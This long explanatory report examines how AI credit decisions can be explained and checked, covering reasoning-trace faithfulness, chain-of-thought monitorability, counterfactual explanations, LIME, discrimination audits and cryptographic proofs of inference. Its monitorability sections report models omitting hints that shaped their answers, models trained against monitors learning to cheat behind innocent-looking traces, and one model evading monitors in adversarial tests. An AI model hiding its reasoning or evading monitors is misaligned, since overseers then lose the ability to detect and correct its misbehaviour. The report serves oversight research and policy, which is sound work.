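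faithful@k = average of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

For a given question, n is the number of traces in which the answer changed to the hinted one, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models' scores stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, scores hardly rose. The paper argues that the rise is a sign of incomplete reporting, because random honest disclosures would have raised scores similarly for every hint.

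I would not put much weight on this part, because steep and flat curves can come simply from different rates of mention. A model that mentions the hint in 10 traces out of 100 scores 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.84 at k = 16, while a model that never mentions it scores zero at any k. Besides, the lender stores only the one trace that came with the decision.

Their best evidence comes from swapping traces between prompts. Let x be the question and x_h the same question with the hint, let c and c_h be the traces the model writes for each, and let p be the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. They calculate two averages:

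direct effect = average of [p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by a trace that the model wrote under the hint's influence but that never mentions the hint. If the probability of the hinted answer rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the trace must have carried the influence, because the hint is no longer there. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Many of these traces therefore influenced the answer, even though they left out the hint that had shaped them. When the metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was mostly larger, which is consistent with a model that already has its answer and then writes a justification.

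Two larger models gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the software that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. They repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and came to the same conclusions.

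The reply does establish that a trace can influence the answer without mentioning the hint, but this doesn't help the refused applicant much. Suppose her postcode made the model focus on her debts in its trace, and that this focus caused the refusal. She could read the trace and still not learn that her postcode mattered. Zaman and Srivastava would call that trace incomplete and Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, but they could agree on every fact about it. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That seems right for someone who is owed the main reason for a decision.

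### Traces as a warning sign

Traces that don't reliably explain individual decisions may still be worth reading. If the lender's model marks down applicants with foreign surnames and mentions the surname in only one in twenty of their traces, the other nineteen applicants get a misleading account. But software that reads every trace would find surnames mentioned repeatedly, and the lender would discover the problem.

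Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the system, since a better monitor can infer more from the same reasoning trace, and some models write traces that are easier to interpret.

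OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changes one thing in the model's situation, as the hint test does, and tests whether the monitor can identify why the behaviour changed. The second uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and tests whether the monitor can identify which approach the model took. The third uses behaviour that researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a programming task, and tests whether the monitor can predict it.

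The score is G-mean². In standard statistical usage, the G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of cheating that the monitor catches and the share of honest work that it clears, so its square is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning traces did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used the hint, also helped. The gain came mainly from the new trace the model wrote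 before replying, and OpenAI notes that the replies themselves revealed less. If a lender asks its model why it refused an applicant and keeps only the reply, it therefore loses the more informative part of the record.

A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". In two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

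#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning traces and better able to control what they contain. It sometimes evaded the monitors in adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection.

OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from those adversarial tests. It also says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, and that there is no evidence that it hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. Less misbehaviour would leave fewer incriminating traces. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths",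 so shorter traces alone do not explain the drop. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do far more tasks without reasoning in writing at all. They report that Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its traces are still legible and informative.

Reduced monitorability makes some other safety figures harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI measures how often its models reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, but according to the system card, it counts only the reasoning that a model writes in its trace. A later model may therefore score lower because it reasons about this less or because it writes less of that reasoning down.

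Nobody outside OpenAI has shown why Astra's traces became less revealing. Press reports say it uses a looped transformer, which runs the computation through the same layers several times before writing anything, so it can take more consecutive steps without producing text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent. They feared that competitors would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

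### Why rewarding good-looking traces makes them worse evidence

If a developer finds a model planning to cheat in its trace and penalises such traces in training, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Suppose that cheating on a task scores 1 point, an honest attempt scores 0.3 on average, and the developer deducts 0.5 whenever a monitor objects to the trace. Cheating openly then scores 0.5, an honest attempt scores 0.3, and cheating with an innocent-looking trace scores the full point, so training favours hidden cheating.

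In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when the monitor's verdict on the reasoning trace counted towards the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while they went on misbehaving. The developer is then left with misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

Developers can also put this pressure on traces by accident. Korbak and colleagues observe that the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training a model to give answers people like may also make its traces more pleasing. People who rate answers may also see the traces and let them affect the rating. Even if traces never affect the scores, a developer who reads them, finds ways models cheat and fixes these one by one may end up with models whose cheating does not appear in the traces.

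Fining a lender for what its model's reasoning traces contain can remove evidence of a problem without fixing it. Suppose a regulator fines the lender whenever a stored trace mentions an applicant's postcode. The lender asks its supplier for a model whose traces never do, and the supplier either trains one or picks the version whose traces mention postcodes least. Refusals could still vary by postcode as much as before, but the lender would avoid the fine and the regulator would lose its best evidence of the problem. A regulator would do better to base the penalty on the lender's decisions, which it can test by changing the postcode and running the application again, and to avoid punishing a lender more harshly because its records revealed the problem.

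Penalising omissions would be a better aim but is also difficult. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who optimise models to mention hints may get models that mention planted hints and nothing else. Barez and colleagues describe a partly successful attempt to train models to produce faithful traces by penalising inconsistencies. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not give the true cause of their answers.

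However, training a model's reasoning directly may make it reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour, but they object to doing so without measuring how much monitorability is lost.

### Proposals to keep traces readable

Several groups want developers to protect monitorability or at least report on it. They include Korbak and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, which is an industry body of large AI developers, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Forum proposed norms in its *Issue Brief* (2026). IAPS published *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, and later the disclosure scheme by Davies and Bearman. The newest proposal, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture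 on monitorability* (2026), came out a week after Astra.

| Proposal | What developers would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Publish monitorability results in system cards and use them in training and release decisions | Mainly the developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | The same, and also prefer designs that need written reasoning and avoid training traces to "look nice" | The developers |
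| Delaney and colleagues | Publish results, and agree with competitors to keep traces readable | Governments, using verification systems they prepare in advance |
| Davies and Bearman | Report five indicators for each major model | Qualified outsiders with access to the raw traces |
| Redwood Research | Report on the design of all near-frontier models, including unreleased ones, and publish a policy on designs that hide reasoning | Outside evaluators, who could interview staff and hear from whistleblowers |

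The five indicators cover different ways monitoring can fail. One is whether outsiders have access to the traces and to enough detail of the model's design to tell whether it still relies on them. The other four measure whether people can read the traces, whether the traces are faithful, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much it helps to read the traces as well as watch the model's actions. Davies and Bearman want several tests of faithfulness because no single one is enough. The hint test detects rationalisation, deleting or altering steps shows whether the answer depends on them, and rewording the trace can expose a hidden code because the rewording would destroy it.

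*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, as presented at the ICML conference in July 2026, was an earlier version of the scheme that requested access to traces and the four measurements. The revision added a request for details of the design, after Astra had shown that a model can keep writing traces while depending on them less.

Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now disclose. They argue that reporting the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. This is somewhat optimistic, since they rate all three developers' reporting as "partial" on everything except the benefit of reading traces, which all three report fully. The developers also use different tests and definitions, so their results are difficult to compare.

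Redwood Research's main measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest run of consecutive computation that a model can do without writing anything a person could read. A looped transformer would have a higher figure. A developer could report the figure for a prototype, so outsiders could object before the design became standard. The measure doesn't show whether a model hides anything, so Redwood Research also wants stress tests in which experts try to make models reason without showing it.

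Reporting alone may not preserve monitorability. Davies and Bearman hope that developers will protect it if losing it harms their reputation, but they point out that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Delaney and colleagues treat preserving monitorability as a coordination problem: every developer might prefer that all traces stay readable, but each fears that a competitor will switch to a cheaper, less readable design. Voluntary agreements may hold if developers give up little by keeping traces readable, but if they must give up a lot, it would probably take law or an international agreement. The Astra case suggests that the sacrifice is not trivial, although OpenAI has published no figure for what a more monitorable design would have given up.

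None of these proposals would have developers show full traces to the public. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way, and the Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending it. Both are concerned that developers may come under pressure to make traces presentable once the public can read them. Developers have other reasons for keeping traces private, including the risk that competitors will use them to copy the model. They therefore often give the people to whom a trace might matter most a summary instead, which Davies and Bearman count as only partial disclosure.

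The lender may be in the same position if it rents its model from a supplier. Entry 7 of its record could then include a summary of the trace under the heading "reasoning". If the trace mentioned the applicant's postcode once in two thousand words, the summary could easily leave it out. The lender could not check the summary against the original or run the tests that require altering a trace. It could still change the application and see whether the answer changes.

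## Explanations made from outside the model, and how far they can be checked

A post-hoc explanation is an account computed after the model has produced its output, usually by running the model again on changed inputs. For example, a lender that cannot read its model's internals and doubts the model's written reasoning can lower the debts or change the postcode on a refused application and see which changes lead to an approval. The explanation is based on the model's behaviour, so it does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

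But one refusal usually has many true explanations of this kind, and the lender chooses which one to send. The applicant sees only that one and has little chance of checking it.

### Several true answers to the same question

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain an automated decision by stating specific changes in the facts about a person that would have led to a different result, with everything else held constant. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. They want these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to disclose how the model works. The EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned information on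 how far different data would have changed the result as one possible way to explain an automated decision.

Suppose the lender's system follows a secret rule: approve anyone with an income of at least 30 or savings of at least 15, in thousands of dollars. It refuses an applicant with an income of 28 and savings of 12. Two statements are now true:

- With 2 more in income, he would have got the loan.
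- With 3 more in savings, he would have got the loan.

The lender chooses which statement to report. If the applicant's pay is fixed but he could save another 3 by the summer, only the statement about savings helps him. The statement about income is just as true, but he may conclude from it that savings don't count.

Wachter and colleagues' method prefers the smallest change. It searches for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

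λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score that would have got the loan. The search raises the weight λ until the score comes close enough to y′. The last term, d, measures how much the application has changed:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

For each item k, the formula divides the change by MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in a comparison group is from the group's median. Suppose the method is comparing a change of 2 in income with a change of 3 in savings, and the typical deviation is 10 for income and 5 for savings. The results are 2/10 = 0.2 for income and 3/5 = 0.6 for savings, so the method reports income, the smaller of the two. If the typical deviation for savings were 20 instead, the savings result would fall to 3/20 = 0.15 and the method would report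 savings. The lender can therefore affect the answer by choosing the comparison group, even when the formula is fixed.

A true counterfactual can also omit the fact that matters most to a regulator. Suppose the secret rule also approves everyone from certain postcodes. Both statements to the applicant remain true, but neither mentions postcodes. As Wachter and colleagues explain, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. The counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students, although the same network produced both sets of predictions.

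Their remedy is to give people several different counterfactuals. That would help the applicant above, but the list can get long. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, used German Credit, a public dataset that describes bank customers by 20 features. They found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person with a common type of black-box model. They also compared two models on a typical customer for whom both made the same prediction. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other.

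A language model makes the list longer still, because its output can change with any word in the documents it reads. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for counterfactuals is essentially the same as searching for adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to an image that make a classifier label it differently. A search through the applicant's documents might find that the model would have approved the loan if his employer's letter had contained one comma fewer. This would be true, but he could do nothing with it. And if the model's answers vary between runs, the lender has to run each altered application many times before it can say what the model would have decided.

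### Fitting a simple formula around one case

A counterfactual names a change that would have been enough. Other methods estimate how much each part of the input counted. A popular one is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's result for each, and fits a simple formula to those results:

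ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

In the loan case, the terms have these meanings:

- x is the application, and f(x) is the number the model returns for it, such as the probability of a refusal.
- z is a copy of the application with some items removed, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which items are still there.
- g is the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the entries in z′.
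- π_x(z) is the influence that a copy has on the fit. It equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast influence falls with distance.
- L adds up the squared differences between the model and the formula, so it is small if the formula imitates the model well on similar applications.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It can simply forbid formulas with more than, say, five items.
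- ξ(x) is the formula with the lowest total, and its weights are the explanation.

Take just two items, the applicant's debts and her postcode, and suppose the model responds like this:

| Debts in the application | Postcode in the application | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 |
| No | No | 0.20 |

The formula g = 0.20 + 0.60 × debts + 0.10 × postcode fits all four rows exactly. According to this explanation, her debts added 60 percentage points to the probability of refusal and her postcode added 10.

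Now suppose the probability is 0.90 when both items are present and 0.20 in the other three rows, because debts raise the model's output only for people who live in certain areas. If all four rows count equally, the best formula gives debts and postcode a weight of 0.35 each. These weights don't show that each item raises the probability only when the other is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple formula if the model is highly non-linear even near the case in question. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing this to the user.

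The method can also return nothing useful. Under the rule about income and savings, small changes to an application with an income of 10 and no savings would all produce refusals, so the fitted weights would be zero. Widening the range of altered copies fixes this but makes the explanation less local. The user has to choose σ, and that choice can change the explanation.

LIME works well for finding mistakes in one's own model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of new messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

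A long text is harder to explain than a decision because f(x), the output that LIME explains, has to be a single number. A credit score is already a number, and the lender can obtain a probability for "refuse". The applicant's letter has no such number. The lender could use the probability that the model writes exactly this letter, but that would vary mostly with phrasing. It could instead ask a yes/no question about the letter, such as whether it mentions debts, but LIME would then explain only the answer to that question. When there are several possible labels, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each one separately, which is practical for ten labels but not for every letter a model might write.

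Even a plain refusal is hard to explain this way if the model writes a reasoning trace first. The probability of "refuse" then depends on the trace, and the model writes new traces for each altered application. Ribeiro and colleagues report that running 5,000 altered copies through a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. A lender would have to generate 5,000 traces, or several times that number to average out chance. Removing an item is also a crude way to alter an application, since leaving the line for debts blank is different from having no debts.

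LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this randomness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty in LIME's results, including uncertainty from sampling, and argues that users should not overlook it.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

A developer who uses LIME to find a bug wants the explanation to be right. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with an adversarial one, where the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. In their standard example, a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated against her, so the bank would prefer one she can't contest.

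The bank does not have to lie to get one. Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that are open to whoever produces an explanation:

- **The method.** They ran four methods on one prediction about one person, using the same model each time. One method gave the largest weight to the first of 12 features, while another gave it to the ninth.
- **The settings.** LIME needs a value for σ and a number of altered copies, and counterfactual methods need a measure of distance.
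- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a person about whom they agreed.
- **The comparison group.** SHAP, another widely used method, compares the person with a reference population. In a made-up example, switching from one group to the whole population moved almost all the weight from one feature to the other.

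This last choice can hide discrimination. If an explanation compares a woman only with other women, it cannot show her sex as a factor, however much her sex affected the result.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so a court can't ask which of several reasonable methods gave the correct one. This may sound too strong, because the income and savings rule is itself a short and complete account of the refusal. The ambiguity comes in when the lender reduces that rule to one sentence. But nobody has a short rule for a language model, and any explanation an applicant could read involves choosing what to leave out.

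Some explanations are still useful to an applicant despite the ambiguity. A counterfactual is a prediction, so the man with an income of 28 can test it by reapplying when he earns 30. If the lender refuses him again, he has a specific complaint, although the lender may answer that it has since updated its model. By contrast, he cannot test a statement that his income "contributed 40%" to the refusal.

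### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines whether someone who receives an explanation can detect that it is false. In its example, a bouncer at a club turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other reason, such as their white shoes. Someone he turns away can check that her shoes are white and that she was refused entry, but she can't check whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

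Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a person into legitimate features and protected ones, which the provider must not use or does not want to admit using. A rule is legitimate if changing the protected features never changes its decision. They then count the legitimate rules that fit a decision the user has seen.

Suppose the lender may use only three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady job, whether she has savings, and whether she has ever defaulted. There are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A legitimate rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. If the lender refuses an applicant with a steady job, no savings and a past default, 128 of these rules would have produced the same decision without using her surname. An explanation that cites any one of the 128 will match everything she knows, so she can't tell from it whether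 the lender used such a rule or looked at her surname. Exactly half of the legitimate rules fit any single decision, however many yes/no facts the lender may use.

If the applicant compares her decision with that of a second applicant who has a different combination of facts, 64 rules fit both decisions, and a third applicant's decision reduces that to 32. But 20 yes/no facts have over a million combinations, so a handful of decisions will always leave an enormous number of rules that fit.

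Only a pair of applicants who match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions can rule out every rule that ignores the protected features. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that any rule that uses protected features has at least one. In the club example, the rejected guest would form such a pair with a white man in white shoes whom the bouncer lets in. Finding an incoherent pair disproves the provider's claim that it ignores protected features, but failing to find one does not prove the claim unless the search covered every possible input.

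The proof works only if the same input always gets the same decision. With a language model, an examiner would have to run both applications many times and compare how often the model refused each.

#### How many pairs it takes

To test how hard such pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a version of German Credit with 24 features. They treated four features as protected: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 customers who were not in the training data, replaced each customer's protected features with those of each of the other 49, and counted how often the predicted credit risk changed. When they replaced all four features together, the prediction changed in 4.25% of pairs on average.

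From these rates they worked out how many pairs an outsider would have to test to be 99% sure of not missing a discriminating model. Their answer for all four features is 160 pairs, but the usual formula gives a lower number. If each pair reveals the problem with probability p, the probability that n pairs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.01 gives n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), which is about 106 for p = 0.0425. Their other figures are also higher than the formula's:

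| Features swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed, according to Le Merrer and Trédan | Pairs needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 106 |

One possible reason is that the networks differed a lot. The 4.25% average had a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points, and a network that rarely reacts to the protected features takes many more pairs to detect than a network at the average.

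An applicant, with one application and one answer, cannot come close to either number. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a provider can limit how many queries it accepts and block people who send too many. For a bank supervisor, 160 pairs is very little work. The experiment is therefore fairly encouraging about what an authority could do if the lender had to answer its queries, although Le Merrer and Trédan describe their results as showing how hard detection is.

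The test depends on which features count as protected. If the lender may use postcodes, a model can refuse people from immigrant neighbourhoods without ever producing an inconsistent pair, because it treats two applicants from the same street identically. An examiner would find this pattern only by comparing refusal rates across groups.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can't check whether a lender's explanations have anything to do with its model unless she can send the model her own inputs. Once she can do that, they argue, she no longer needs the explanations and should test the decisions directly, with test data she has chosen. They leave open how much she can establish by queries alone. Their argument also assumes that the model she tests is the one that decides real applications, which she can't confirm from outside.

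### Proving that the explanation followed the agreed method

Cryptography can take away some of the lender's choices. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a protocol in which a bank sends each customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly. The proof-carrying output described earlier shows that an answer complies with a published rule. ExpProof shows that an explanation came from a particular secret model by a particular method. The protocol works as follows:

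1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It can fix LIME's settings in the same way or publish them.
2. The bank also commits to a secret random number. The customer sends a random number of her own with her application.
3. The sum of the two numbers determines the altered copies that LIME will use. Neither side controls the sum, so the bank can't keep drawing copies until it gets an explanation it likes.
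4. The bank runs the committed model on the application and on every altered copy, fits the formula, and proves that it did each step as specified.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

To save computation, Yadav and colleagues avoid redoing steps whose results are easier to check. For example, fitting the formula means finding the best weights among infinitely many. With a single calculation, the bank can prove that its weights come within a small margin of the best possible result, without proving that it carried out the search.

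With standard LIME on neural networks, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a 13-kilobyte proof, which the customer could check in 0.12 seconds. Yadav and colleagues measured this on a server with 64 processors, using 300 altered copies per explanation. The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests they also tested had five or six decision trees. They also developed a variant that finds the nearest application with the opposite result and explains the model's behaviour there, so that clear-cut refusals do not get empty explanations. This variant took nearly five minutes.

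A customer who receives a valid proof knows that the bank used the same model to refuse her and to explain the refusal, and that it did not choose the altered copies or adjust the settings to suit her case. The proof does not show that the explanation is informative. If LIME's formula fits the model badly, as in the example where debts and postcode mattered only together, ExpProof certifies only that the bank computed the bad fit correctly. The bank also chose the method and the initial settings, unless a regulator did.

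The proof also doesn't show that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations, and ExpProof would then prove that those explanations were genuine. They say that preventing this would take a zero-knowledge proof of how the bank trained the model. Researchers are now working on such proofs for language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters (weights), although these times are for a challenge of only 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Even a complete proof of training would help only if someone had first checked that the training method and data were acceptable.

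### How far proofs for language models had come by late 2026

The networks in ExpProof had fewer than a thousand weights, while a language model has billions. For these larger models, developers have concentrated on the simpler task of proving that a committed model produced a given text from a given prompt. Such proofs would make it practical to show every applicant that the same model assessed her, which until recently was possible for a language model only in principle.

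ExpProof's own tools are hard to scale up. It uses a library called ezkl. When *NanoZK* (2026) tested ezkl on parts of a language model, the proofs grew to over 14 megabytes at a modest model width before the machine ran out of memory. *NanoZK* instead splits the model into parts and proves each separately, using a few kilobytes per part. Other specialised systems include *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, which handled models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the earlier zkLLM, which handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that proving one run took 388.3 seconds.

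Anthropic released a much larger system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In a comparison by Anthropic, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

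*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another recent system, which covers longer texts and also proves that the model made its random choices using an agreed seed. The system is not zero-knowledge, and a company that used it with a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Keeps the weights secret |
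|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes, including the explanation | 13 KB | 0.12 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

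These measurements come from different hardware and tasks, so they show roughly how far the field has moved but can't be used to rank the systems. Proving also takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A lender could easily afford that for a loan decision, but a chatbot company probably couldn't afford it for every message.

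#### Proofs about a slightly different model

The main obstacle is that companies don't run their models in a form that these systems can prove. Ordinary serving software produces the small rounding differences that can spoil a replay, while a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version that behaves similarly but not identically. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from conventional software with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's top-ranked token at every position. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge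 and arithmetic.

A lender that wanted proofs would therefore have to make its decisions with the whole-number version and validate that version separately. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary serving software, including its random choices. The claim needs independent confirmation because Song is a single independent researcher, the largest reported figures for bigger models cover only parts of the computation, and Song lists part of the paper's zero-knowledge argument as still open.

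FlashProve has other limits that matter for a loan. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, which might cover an application form and brief criteria but not a full credit file. By default it checks one token, which would be enough for the word "refuse" but not for a reasoning trace before it. It can check every token of a reply by a looser standard, but Solberg notes that it doesn't verify random choices and would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Anthropic has proved the protocol's security with a formal proof checker, but according to Help Net Security it doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Infobae reports that Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

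None of these language-model systems explains a refusal, but in principle a lender could combine one with ExpProof's approach to prove that a LIME explanation of a language model's decision was computed correctly. At FlashProve's speed, a proof covering 300 altered applications of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes on one H100. That is a lot of computation, but not too much to consider for a disputed mortgage. The explanation would still be a simple formula fitted to a complicated model, and it would depend on the choices made in fitting it. Each correctly computed explanation would also give outsiders a little more information for copying the model.

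The proofs are more useful to the examiner who tests decisions directly. She can run her inconsistent pairs and fifty thousand invented applications on the model behind a published commitment. Each applicant receives a proof that the same model decided their case, so the lender can't show the examiner a fair model and use another for customers. Anthropic lists a similar use for FlashProve, in which independent evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. If the examiner finds that refusals rise in certain postcodes, the commitment also preserves the exact model for anyone who is later allowed to inspect its internals.

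## What examining the model's internals adds

An examiner who obtains the lender's model gets billions of weights, and can run the model on the refused application to get a set of activations. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's outputs by identifying the internal computations that cause them. It doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself, as a reasoning trace does, or infer an explanation from the model's answers, as LIME does. In principle, it could show whether the applicant's debts or her postcode led to the refusal. So far, researchers can explain outputs this way only for some short prompts, and each explanation is a hypothesis they have to test.

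### From activations to features

A model's neurons, the small units that do much of the computing in each layer, are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a likely reason. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A neuron that is active while the model reads an application might relate to debt, but also to French verbs and cricket scores.

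Researchers get around this by training a second network, often called a sparse dictionary, to describe the same activations with a much larger number of units. These units are called features, and only a few of them are active at any time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part called the MLP, which processes the information at each position. The dictionary learns to reproduce what the MLPs put out:

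a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

ŷ = Σ W_dec · a, summed over this layer and the layers below it

Here x is the set of activations entering a layer, and W_enc is a table of learned weights that turns them into feature activations, a. JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold to zero. A second table, W_dec, turns the remaining features into ŷ, an estimate of the MLP's real output y. Training makes this total as small as possible:

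Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

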